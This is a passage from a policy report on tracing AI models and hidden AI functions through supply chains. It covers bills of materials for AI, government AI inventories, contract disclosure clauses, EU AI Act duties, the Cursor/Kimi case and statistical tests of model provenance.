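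Documentation of AI models has similar gaps. Developers often describe a model in a "model card", a short document about its training, uses and limits, and the G7 group suggests linking to these cards. In a study published in 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers usually described the training but often left out the sections on limitations and evaluation. A vendor that copied such a card into its SBOM for AI would disclose little about when the model fails. The study measured whether developers had filled in the sections, so even the completed ones may contain errors.

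### The case for requiring them

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a June 2026 memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson argue that organisations cannot manage the risks of AI supply chains without bills of materials for AI. Buyers who can see where models and data came from can avoid poor ones, which gives suppliers a reason to improve. Customers can also quickly find out whether a newly discovered problem in a model affects them. Friedman spent years leading the US government's work on SBOMs, so he knows the practical difficulties well but is not a neutral judge of whether SBOMs are worth the effort.

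The memo does not recommend making the G7 list compulsory. Friedman and Leiserson count 48 fields in it (its lists add up to 50) and object that a voluntary document cannot serve as a minimum. They also think some fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to complete consistently. If governments required bills of materials for AI before anyone had agreed on the contents, vendors would have to prepare different versions for different customers and might oppose the idea.

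The memo proposes first requiring contractors to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in their AI systems, and to be able to tell quickly whether a new problem affects them. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software components. Meanwhile, a working group of companies, researchers and officials would agree on a short list of fields for the inventory. Under the memo's model legislation, an official has 540 days to publish the list, and government contracts must require it within a further 180 days.

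With this first step, deployers would not get the list, but they could ask questions about it. Congress has already used this approach for hardware by requiring government contractors to certify that they do not use components from three Chinese companies. A university could ask a vendor to certify that nothing in its machines analyses faces. A vendor with proper records would be less likely to answer wrongly than the suppliers at Waterloo, though the deployer would still have to trust the answer. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this weakness and suggest that contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification would help.

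The memo's shorter list would be easier to complete, but less useful for finding hidden functions. Its 21 suggested fields cover the names, versions, sources, licences and origins of models and datasets. They omit a model's intended use, inputs and outputs because, according to the memo, these need more work before companies can describe them consistently. In the snack machine example, a buyer would see the name "AgeNet 2.0" and perhaps a link to further documentation, but no statement that the model estimates age and gender from faces. The memo is concerned with security, and a list designed mainly for tracing compromised models can reasonably leave out what the models do, but a list meant to warn deployers about hidden functions has to include it.

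### Trade secrets, cost and unread lists

Many large developers treat their training data and the ancestry of their models as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson concede that these details will often be missing for the most widely used models. They would still keep the fields for these details and have vendors record what is missing, hoping that customers will start to demand more.

The objection is weaker for hidden functions. A deployer needs to know that a product scores job applicants, but can usually manage without knowing which documents the model was trained on. A company may have good reasons to protect its methods, but hiding the existence of the scoring from the organisation that relies on it seems to protect no legitimate secret.

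Cost is a more serious problem, especially for information that no tool can collect automatically. In ENISA's survey, 28% of respondents, and 36% of those in large organisations, regarded SBOMs as a mandatory burden, although 74% had already automated at least part of generating an SBOM for each release. The survey is only weak evidence that small companies can afford SBOMs. Very small and small firms were far more likely than large ones to report a mature, automated process (23% and 25%, against 6%), but they made up only about 16% of the sample, and many of the very small firms sell SBOM tools or services. A ten-person company that makes door-entry systems may find the work much harder. Describing what a model was trained on or where it fails also takes human effort that an SBOM generator cannot replace.

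Even a complete SBOM has no effect unless someone reads it. Only 7% of ENISA's respondents had fully closed the gap between producing SBOMs and using them. Security and engineering teams were the main readers, while only 5% of organisations reported use by their procurement teams, who decide what to buy.

Because SBOMs are meant for computers to read, a deployer could have software search every SBOM it receives for libraries that analyse faces, run models or connect to AI services. This would catch well-known components but not an obscure one called ak-core. Someone would then have to ask the vendor what each suspicious component was for. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that an SBOM for AI is not enough without other tools.

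The list can still help a deployer that never read it. Friedman and Leiserson point out that if a product contains something its bill of materials omits, the discrepancy can itself be a breach of contract. A contractual promise of a complete list would protect the deployer much as a warranty that the vendor has disclosed every AI function would.

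## AI inventories

Each entry in a deployer's AI inventory describes a use, such as screening job applicants or reading chest scans, whereas a software bill of materials lists the parts of a product. The same model may serve many uses, and a use may depend on several models.

The people who fill in an inventory can list only the AI they know about. In January 2024 the University of Waterloo would not have listed its snack machines, and the hospital whose records system ranks referral letters would leave that system out today. An incomplete inventory can also mislead, because a manager who finds no entry for a product may assume that somebody checked it.

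Inventories work better when someone in the organisation already knows about the AI function. An IT technician may have read in the release notes that the recruitment software now ranks applicants, while the lawyer responsible for legal notices has not. Sending the inventory form to both of them could uncover the ranking function.

### The US federal inventory

Most US federal agencies must list their AI uses every year, send the list to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and publish a version of it. OMB's director set the current policy in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory requirement.

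The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has up to 23 fields for an ordinary use. They cover the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, the data behind it and any demographic variables it relies on. Nine more apply to deployed "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to jobs and housing. An agency that bought the system must name the vendor. The form has no field for the vendor's own suppliers or for the model inside the product, so an agency can complete it without looking beyond the vendor.

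M-25-21 uses a statutory definition of "AI system" that excludes any common commercial product with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor. But under the broader inventory instructions, agencies must include AI embedded in other systems and should report it if in doubt. For twenty everyday uses, such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents and sorting incoming emails, an agency only has to certify that it has them, though it must still report any high-impact use individually.

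M-25-21 presumes that AI used to assess patients' risk is high-impact, so a federal hospital with the hidden triage model could not treat it like an email-sorting tool. But staff would not add the model to the inventory if they thought the waiting list was in date order.

Another gap comes from M-25-21's definition of AI, which excludes software that follows only rules written by people. An agency could leave a scoring formula out of its inventory if the vendor's programmers wrote it by hand, even though a learned formula with the same effect on applicants would belong there.

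The latest inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) notes that agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the rise at 69%, apparently because it starts from a higher total for 2024.

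It is hard to tell how much of the growth is new AI and how much is better reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the figures for Brookings, told FedScoop it was "probably both and also NASA". NASA reported 425 uses, up from about 18. It seems more likely that NASA had been under-reporting than that it adopted some 400 AI systems in one year. Brookings also found that some offices were unsure what to report and in how much detail.

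In December 2023 GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reviewed the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies, found many errors, and told 15 of the agencies to add required information and follow the guidance. Its auditors compared what the agencies had reported with the reporting rules. That kind of audit can find an empty field but is unlikely to find a product that nobody knew contained AI.

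### When a federal vendor uses AI unasked

OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, addresses hidden AI more directly. Vought (2025) warns that vendors will increasingly use AI where the government "may not anticipate" it. Agencies must therefore decide whether circumstances justify requiring vendors to disclose their use of AI, and should consider requiring notice before a vendor adds an AI feature to a product it already supplies. The memorandum has applied to new contracts since the autumn of 2025, but neither clause is compulsory.

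M-25-22's rules for buying AI also exempt common commercial products that are widely available to the public and have substantial purposes besides AI. The exemption sensibly spares agencies from treating every word processor as an AI purchase, but it leaves out many of the products most likely to surprise a buyer. Most products with a hidden AI function have a substantial purpose besides AI, which is often why nobody suspects they contain it.

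The General Services Administration, which runs contracts that agencies across the government use, has since proposed a stronger clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system used in performing it, and to give 30 days' notice before adding a new AI service provider. The definition of service provider included firms that supplied AI indirectly and had no contract with the government, so the duty could have reached several tiers up the supply chain.

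The draft was meant for contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". An official ordering snack machines would have had no reason to include it.

After objections from industry, GSA published a much-changed draft of the clause on 17 June 2026. It covers only large language models that process government data, and it exempts models embedded in common commercial products and those that are "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out that the draft does not define this phrase. A face detector would fall outside the clause because it is not a language model. A language model that summarised calls in a telephone system might also fall outside it, as incidental to the purchase.

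GSA's revised proposed clause seems to drop the general duty to disclose all AI systems. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) does not list it among the remaining notice duties. Contractors would still have to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a language model or one of its suppliers.

Where the revised clause does apply, it covers firms far up the supply chain, with separate duties for the firm that develops a model, the firm that hosts it, the firm that adapts it to a purpose and the firm that delivers the finished service. The main contractor must pass these duties on or obtain attestations, which are formal statements from the firms that they have met the requirements. The contractor must also report any known breach by those firms within 72 hours, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare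 (2026) in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Nobody has to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets.

Pullin and colleagues observe that some of these firms may not know they are supporting a federal contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the firms that use its model, so nobody can impose the duties on it. GSA issued the June text as a draft for comment before deciding on any formal rule.

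### California's count went from none to six

A 2023 California law requires an annual inventory of the state's high-risk automated decision systems. These are systems that assist or replace human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, education, jobs or criminal justice. In the first survey, 198 of 204 state agencies replied and none reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

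That was wrong. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the corrections department has used a program called COMPAS to score prisoners for at least a decade. Fraud-detection software at the state's employment department also paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020.

The state asked its agencies to classify their own software and accepted their answers. Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, told CalMatters (2025) that it was up to each agency to interpret the law. Even where an agency had a contract for a system, he said, "we don't know how or if they're using it".

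The second inventory appeared in June 2026 and lists six high-risk systems in use. Three help to assess prisoners and people on parole. The others monitor students during remote exams, detect AI-written essays and look for fraudulent unemployment claims. At least four of the six come from outside vendors, but none was hidden, because the agencies had bought these products for the purposes that made them high-risk. California's first survey therefore failed to identify AI bought for high-risk purposes, which is much easier than finding hidden AI.

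The state credits the improvement to closer checking, including meetings with agencies. But the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes interviews only with the ten agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Six of them withdrew their reports after reassessing their answers. The other 165 agencies that returned the survey had reported no high-risk systems. These checks were good at removing doubtful entries but could not find a system at an agency that had reported none.

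One of the withdrawn entries was software for surveillance cameras at the California Science Center. The Center confirmed that the software's automated decision features were switched off and that it had no plans to use them. Leaving the software out is reasonable under a law about systems in use. But keeping it on the list, with a note that the features are off, would be more useful to anyone worried about hidden functions, because an update or a change of settings could switch the features on.

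The inventory also contains little information about suppliers further up the chain. It names OpenAI as the source of the model in a tool that the state's cannabis regulator is building to check packaging. The entries for the exam-monitoring and essay-checking products describe each product's function and the data it uses, but do not name any models inside it.

### British and Dutch registers

Since 2024, British central government departments have had to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 37% of 87 public bodies said they were using AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey also counted AI that the rule does not cover, such as tools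 for internal office work.

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the national algorithm register. Organisations had no general legal duty to use the register, and many of the systems were still experiments. Because the count relied on the organisations' answers, it leaves out any AI they did not know about.

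In both countries, the registers were missing AI that public bodies could have reported. Better forms and firmer deadlines would help with that, but they would do little to uncover AI that an organization doesn't know it has, such as a clinic's telephone system that records callers' moods.

### Financial registers that reach subcontractors

Financial regulators have gone further in making firms look beyond their direct suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the register must also list certain subcontractors. The direct supplier has rank one, its subcontractor rank two, and so on.

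Suppose a bank in Lisbon rents software to process loan applications, and its vendor relies on a scoring service that runs on a foundation model. The bank's register could list the vendor at rank one, the scoring service at rank two and the model's developer at rank three, while no ordinary AI inventory described so far would include all three.

However, the register is meant to keep banks running, so a firm must list a subcontractor if a disruption there would impair the security or continuity of the service. If the vendor had also added a function that predicts which applicants will complain, that function could fail without delaying any loans. The bank could then leave the function's supplier out of the register, even though the function might do a great deal of harm while working normally.

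The standard form also has no category for AI. Firms choose from service types such as "data analysis" and "software as a service". An official could find a model developer's name in the register and still not learn that the bank's software used a model.

Firms found the registers difficult to fill in. In a 2024 trial with about a thousand financial firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, though half of the rest failed fewer than five. The checks looked for problems such as missing or inconsistent entries, so a register can pass every check and still omit a subcontractor that the vendor never mentioned.

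Banks also keep inventories of their models, and did so before the current interest in AI. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve told American banks to apply the same controls to vendors' models as to their own, even if the vendor kept the code secret. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's expectations, in effect since May 2024, also cover vendors' models. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Singapore's central bank proposed in November 2025 that financial firms keep an up-to-date inventory of all their AI.

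A bank's model inventory is probably better than a small firm's AI inventory, because the bank has specialist staff for this work and a supervisor who may ask to see the result. But those specialists are likely to concentrate on lending and trading, and could easily overlook a ranking function in the bank's hiring software.

### A register that vendors must join

The register planned under the EU's AI Act relies on providers as well as deployers. Before selling most kinds of high-risk AI system, the provider must enter the system in an EU database. A public body that wants to use the system must also register its use, and must not use the system if it finds that it is missing from the database. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which include these duties.

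Private companies do not have to register their use of AI, but they could search most of the database. A haulage company in Rotterdam, for example, could look up its recruitment software and find that the vendor had registered it for ranking applicants. This would be better than asking the recruiters, but it would work only if the vendor had recognised the ranking function as high-risk AI and registered it when adding it.

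Friedman and Leiserson propose contractor inventories for the United States. These would also put the work on vendors, but buyers would have no public database to search.

### Asking staff, asking vendors and watching the network

An organisation can also look for AI in its network traffic, without relying on what anybody knows or admits. Its firewall or web gateway records which outside addresses its computers contact. Discovery software compares these with a catalogue of known AI services and reports any matches. Encryption normally hides what a computer sends, but the destination usually stays visible. If a hospital's records server contacted an AI model provider every time a referral letter arrived, the software would probably report the connection.

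This method has large gaps. A model that runs inside a device may not connect to any outside server. AI in rented software is even harder to detect, because the deployer's computers connect only to the vendor, whose servers then send the data on. A machine with its own mobile connection bypasses the deployer's network. The catalogue may also lack a small or new AI service, or be unable to distinguish it from other customers of a large cloud company.

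The three methods would give different results in three of the cases discussed earlier:

| Hidden function | Asking staff | Asking the vendor | Watching the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis in a snack machine | Fails, since nobody knows | Fails if the vendor does not know either | At most shows a connection to the manufacturer's cloud service |
| Triage in a hospital's records system | Fails, since staff think the list is in date order | Should work, since the vendor described it in a manual | Works if the hospital's server contacts a known AI service directly |
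| Ranking in rented recruitment software | Fails unless somebody read the release notes | Should work, since the vendor added it | Shows only a connection to the vendor |

Asking the vendor looks best in the table, provided the question is about functions and the vendor answers honestly. But a vendor may simply repeat what its own supplier believes, and even a written assurance can be wrong, as MARS's was at Waterloo. An attestation from the company that wrote the software would have been worth far more, but the university did not know which company that was.

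Self-reporting is less effective than network monitoring or vendor inquiries for finding hidden functions, but an organisation still needs it. Network monitoring may show that a server contacts an AI service, and a vendor may confirm that its product produces a score, but only the deployer's staff can say whether anyone uses that score to reject a tenant or postpone an operation.

Much of the difficulty comes from asking staff to list their AI. They could instead list every product they have bought and mark each as containing AI, not containing AI, or not yet checked. The snack machines would then at least have been listed as unchecked. An organisation with thousands of products would have to set priorities, and could reasonably start with anything that has a camera or microphone or handles information about people.

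An organization can also start its inventory from the decisions it makes. If asked how they choose whom to interview, the recruiters at the haulage company in Denver would say that they take the first twenty names on the list. Comparing that list with the times the applications arrived would take a few minutes and would show that something other than arrival time determined the order.

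## Tracing a foundation model through several tiers of suppliers

The recruiters at the haulage company in Denver could find out in a few minutes that something was ranking their applicants, but not whose model was doing it. They may need to know whose it is if the developer admits that the model scores foreign qualifications badly, a government bans it, or a rejected applicant wins damages that the company wants to recover from the firm at fault. The company can't act on any of these events unless it knows that its software relies on that model.

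### What four handovers do to a fact

Suppose the developer is at tier four and tells its customers about the problem with foreign qualifications. The news has to pass from tier four to tier three, from three to two, from two to the vendor, and from the vendor to the haulage company. If each firm passes it on with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it arrives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% of the time. The 0.8 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

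| Chance of success at each handover | After one | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |

For the news to arrive 95% of the time, each handover would have to succeed almost 99% of the time.

The least realistic assumption here is that handovers fail independently. If each handover still succeeds 80% of the time, but the failures always occur in the same chains, perhaps because some industries use a standard disclosure form and others have none, the information arrives 80% of the time. If no chain has more than one failure, it arrives only 20% of the time. Firms in one industry tend to copy each other's contracts, so the actual rate is probably somewhat above 41% if handovers succeed 80% of the time on average.

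The haulage company's chance of learning about the problem rises from 41% to 59% if it also has a separate 30% chance of reading about it in the press or a public register. Updates make it harder for the company to stay informed, because each new model needs a new message. At 41% per message, the company would hear about the original model and two replacements only 7% of the time.

There is some data on the first handover. The model-sharing website Hugging Face has fields for a model's licence and for how its maker derived it from an earlier model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) covers 317,133 language models and reports that more than half of these fields are empty. If the first handover succeeds half the time and each of the other three succeeds 80% of the time, the fact reaches the end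 of the chain 26% of the time. That figure is probably too low for commercial products, since many of the models on the site are experiments that no vendor would sell.

### What a public map can add

Instead of tracing each supplier in turn, a deployer could try looking up its vendor in the dataset that Cen and colleagues built from 13,000 public documents. Some entries go beyond the direct supplier. One records that ByteDance gets OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. Another records that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, which a client's own contract with IBM might not mention.

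The relationships in the map are mostly correct. A language model extracted them, and when Cen and colleagues tried to check 50 by hand, they found 45 correct in every respect they examined. They could not check four, and one confused a proposed deal with an established one. The map is less complete than it is accurate, and it leaves out private deals. About 80% of the relationships appear in only one document, and the searches were in English, from San Francisco, for words such as "partnership" and "acquisition".

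In the dataset, the best-connected 10% of firms account for 80% of established ties between companies and 85% of ties that involve AI models. Cen and colleagues also sum the squares of the firms' shares, a standard measure of concentration. By that measure, the 1,204 firms in the model part of the network are as concentrated as 28 firms with equal shares would be.

These figures count documented relationships, not sales, and Cen and colleagues think revenue would show even more concentration. Some of the pattern must come from their method, because they began by searching for 36 model developers, which would make those firms turn up most often. Still, few people in the industry would be surprised that most products rely on a small number of developers. This makes tracing easier in one respect, because a deployer that doesn't know whose model it is using can start with a few dozen likely developers,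 even if each has published many versions.

### Why a model is harder to trace than a software library

A foundation model often loses its name, version number and original hash as it passes from one supplier to the next, whereas the software library Log4j usually keeps its name and version number when a vendor builds it into a product, and anyone can compare its hash with the original.

In fine-tuning, a firm trains an existing model further on its own examples, such as old job applications. This changes the weights, so the hash no longer matches, and the firm normally gives the result a new name. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, also changes the hash. In a merger, someone combines the weights of two or more models, so the result has several parent models. In distillation, a developer trains a second, usually smaller model to imitate the answers of the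 first. The second model need not contain any of the first one's weights, but it may still have picked up its mistakes.

Rented models are also hard to trace because the developer can replace the model without changing its name. Vendors also use routing, which means sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, perhaps from a different company. The model behind a product can therefore change from one request to the next. Neumann and Singh expect AI agents to make tracing harder, since an agent may find and choose an outside service in the middle of a task.

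The G7's list for AI has a field for a model's ancestry, but filling it in may not explain the product's behaviour. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between a salad, from which a cook can remove one ingredient, and a blended soup. If the soup tastes wrong, the cause may be the combination of ingredients, which tasting each one separately would not reveal.

### When every component passes and the product fails

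American regulators apply a rule of thumb to hiring called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often, they usually treat that as evidence of discriminatory effect. Suppose a recruitment product combines a CV reader from one firm with a ranking model from another, and the CV reader discards applications it cannot interpret.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate as a share of men's |
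|---|---|---|---|
| CV reader | 90% | 80% | 89% |
| Ranking model | 50% | 44% | 88% |
| Both in turn | 45% | 35% | 78% |

Each supplier can truthfully report that its component satisfies the rule, but the product breaks it because two small disparities have multiplied. Components can also interact in subtler ways, for instance if the CV reader drops the dates of maternity leave and the ranking model then treats the gap as unemployment.

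Sharma and Molamohammadi studied this problem in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (April 2026). They searched three academic databases for work on hiring software, bias and accountability, and read three laws to see how each divides responsibility: the EU's AI Act, New York City's Local Law 144 and Colorado's 2024 Act, which the state has since replaced. They did not test any software.

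They describe four difficulties. Nobody can judge bias by looking at components separately. Once somebody finds bias, nobody can tell which component caused it. The employer has the legal duty to fix it, but the vendor has the technical means. And because responsibility is spread across firms, none has both the information and the control to make the whole product fair. Updates make all four worse, since a vendor may not keep old versions and an employer may not record its settings.

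New York's law requires employers to have their hiring tools audited for bias every year, but it puts no duties on vendors, which can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite one study in which only 5% of employers had posted the required audit reports, and another that found widespread gaps in 116 audits. The law is not working well by these measures, but supply chains may not be the reason. An employer may also fail to post a report because it is indifferent or has decided that the law does not cover its software.

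Sharma and Molamohammadi also argue that even if every firm cooperated, none would see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong. An employer that knows its applicants' sex and who got an interview can calculate the bottom row of the table without knowing what is in the product. But it cannot tell from those numbers which supplier to blame, and that matters most when it seeks recourse.

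### Information duties in the EU AI Act

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act require firms to pass information down the supply chain. Article 53(1)(b) covers providers of general-purpose models, which are roughly the foundation models discussed here. They must keep up-to-date documentation for firms that intend to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for those firms to meet their own duties, and give details including the model's permitted uses, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data.

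Article 25(4) covers high-risk systems, which include most software for ranking job applicants. The system's provider and any firm that supplies a component, tool or service for it must sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

Suppose a different haulage company, in Rotterdam, rents recruitment software whose vendor buys the ranking from a scoring service that runs on a foundation model. On paper, the Act covers every handover. The model's developer must document the model for the scoring service, the scoring service must agree with the vendor what information to provide, and a separate article requires the vendor to give the haulage company instructions. If all three firms complied, the figures in the table of handovers would be much too pessimistic.

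Article 25(4), like the EU's database of high-risk systems, works only if the vendor recognises that its product is high-risk. It is unclear whether the vendor needs an agreement with the scoring service's suppliers, with which it has no contract. Neither article entitles the Rotterdam company to receive documents directly, and both allow suppliers to protect trade secrets.

Article 25(4) exempts people who publish free and open-source tools or components, unless these are general-purpose models. Article 53(1)(b) exempts providers of open-source models if the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model are public, but this exemption does not cover the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". Open-source providers are presumably exempt because anyone can read what is already public, but the empty fields on Hugging Face suggest that they often publish too little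 for this reasoning to hold.

Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market when Article 53 took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Article 25(4), like the Act's other high-risk rules, will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. For now, the duty to pass on information covers the handover from a foundation model's provider to the firm that builds on it, but not that firm's handover to the next company.

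### Cursor's undisclosed base model

In March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its programming tool Cursor, and presented it as evidence of its own research. Anysphere did not mention that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer known as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's internet traffic through a program that displayed each request, and saw the model listed in the requests as `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`.

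Anysphere confirmed the connection the same day, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

For a software firm whose programmers use Cursor, Anysphere is the tier-one supplier, Fireworks is tier two and Moonshot is tier three. Fireworks and Anysphere both knew the model came from Moonshot, but Anysphere did not pass this on to its customers. The number of tiers was therefore not the problem. Anysphere had reasons to keep quiet, since investors valued it at nearly $30 billion as an AI research company and some customers are wary of Chinese technology. If a model of disclosure gives every handover the same chance of failure, it leaves out the possibility that the firm nearest the customer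 has the most to lose from telling.

Fynn was also lucky, because the previous version of the product had blocked this kind of interception and Anysphere soon blocked it again. Fynn would have learned nothing from the traffic if the company had given the model a neutral name.

An Anysphere executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2 came from the Kimi base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. If so, Anysphere used about three times as much as Moonshot had. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Anysphere would therefore probably have its own duties in the EU, limited to what it changed. Its customers would still not have received the Article 53(1)(b) documents, because they use a finished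 tool rather than building Composer 2 into their own AI systems.

The episode helped prompt a congressional investigation. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American firms use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. A firm can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Both committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, so they have a motive to stress the danger, but models from any country are hard to track for the same reason. A free download needs no contract and produces no invoice, so a firm that searches its accounts for AI suppliers will not find the model's developer.

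Some firms can list the foundation models they use when Congress asks. DoorDash, the food delivery company, reported that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. DoorDash has its own engineers and chose the models itself. A restaurant that buys an ordering system would find it much harder to list the models in it.

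### Looking for Claude in defence contracts

Early in 2026 the US defence department designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use them. Anthropic called the designation unprecedented for an American company and challenged it in court. Contractors had to work out whether and where they were using Claude.

The government could identify its own direct use of Claude fairly easily. Goodwin (2026) reported in March that the Treasury, State and Health departments had confirmed they were phasing Claude out, and that the General Services Administration had removed Anthropic from its purchasing schedule. Contractors were less sure what the designation prohibited. Mayer Brown (2026) read the Pentagon's letter as covering only its own purchases. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises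 Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Anthropic similarly argued that the law allowed a designation to cover the use of Claude in defence contracts but not in a contractor's work for other customers.

The narrow reading, which limits the ban to defence work, restricts contractors less but requires them to keep more detailed records. A firm under a complete ban has to know which of its tools contain Claude. If the ban covers only defence work, the firm also has to know which contracts each tool was used on, and a proofreading program that runs on every employee's laptop may have been used on all of them.

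In *We Don't Use Anthropic*, Meyer describes a supplier that was about to promise a customer that it used no Anthropic tools on the customer's account. Meyer advised it to wait. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms both offer Claude alongside other models, and programs that combine several AI services can pass a task to Claude without the user noticing. Meyer writes that hundreds of products run on Claude without advertising it. He gives no source for the number, but the practice isn't surprising, and the supplier could not have known from its own software licences whether the products it used ran on Claude.

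The main American clause on banned suppliers shows how much the government normally expects a contractor to find out. When the government issues an order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supplied or used anything from the banned source. They must report what they find within three business days and describe within ten how they are dealing with it (Mayer Brown, 2026). The duties pass down to subcontractors at every tier.

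The clause defines a reasonable inquiry as one designed to uncover information the firm already possesses, and does not require an audit. A contractor whose proofreading vendor never mentioned Claude has no such information. Its agreement with that vendor also may not count as a subcontract, because it bought the program for the whole business and not for the defence contract. The duty can therefore miss the tool even if it covers every tier of subcontractor.

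### Testing a model when its weights are available

A deployer that cannot rely on its suppliers' answers might test the model directly. It can use a model provenance test to infer which model it has, or which earlier model that one came from, without relying on the model's name or documents. Asking the model to identify itself is unreliable, because a model trained on another model's answers may give that model's name, and a vendor can instruct it to give any name.

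The best results come from comparing weights. Training starts from random numbers. Two models that began separately have no reason to match weight by weight, even if they learned from the same data, whereas a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Take the weights of the suspected copy and of the possible parent.
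2. Calculate how similar the corresponding weights are.
3. Shuffle the order of the internal units in one model, adjusting their connections so that it behaves exactly as before, and calculate the similarity again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times to see how much similarity arises by chance.
5. If the original similarity exceeds nearly all the shuffled results, conclude that the models are related.

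With 999 shuffles, two unrelated models would score higher than every shuffled version in only one test in a thousand. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 published models and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. Someone could defeat the first test by shuffling a copied model's units before releasing it, so the researchers designed a second test that first matches up the units by how they respond. The second test also works when someone has removed layers or retrained some of them.

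This test would very likely have connected Composer 2 with Kimi, if Anysphere had allowed anyone to run it. It would not link a distilled model to its parent if the distilled model was trained from a fresh random start, because the two would share no weights. It also cannot identify a parent that the tester did not include in the comparison.

Another method infers missing information from the files published alongside the weights. Ajibode and colleagues trained software to predict a model's blank fields from its tags and the settings in its configuration file. The software identified a model's type correctly 97.7% of the time and its intended task 91.3% of the time. With the blanks filled in, they could trace how one model became another in 131,788 chains, up from 31,795. Some of those links will be wrong, since they are predictions. The method is good for cleaning up a public library of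 models, but it offers little protection against a vendor that edits the configuration file, and it does not apply to a rented model.

### Testing a model through its answers

Most deployers can only send a product questions and read what comes back. Ivica Nikolić and colleagues published a test for this situation in 2025:

1. Choose a large number of short, random prompts.
2. Have the suspected copy and the possible parent each continue every prompt by one word or part of a word, and count how often they agree.
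3. Compare the suspected copy with several unrelated models in the same way.
4. If it agrees with the possible parent significantly more than with any of the others, conclude that it derives from that parent.

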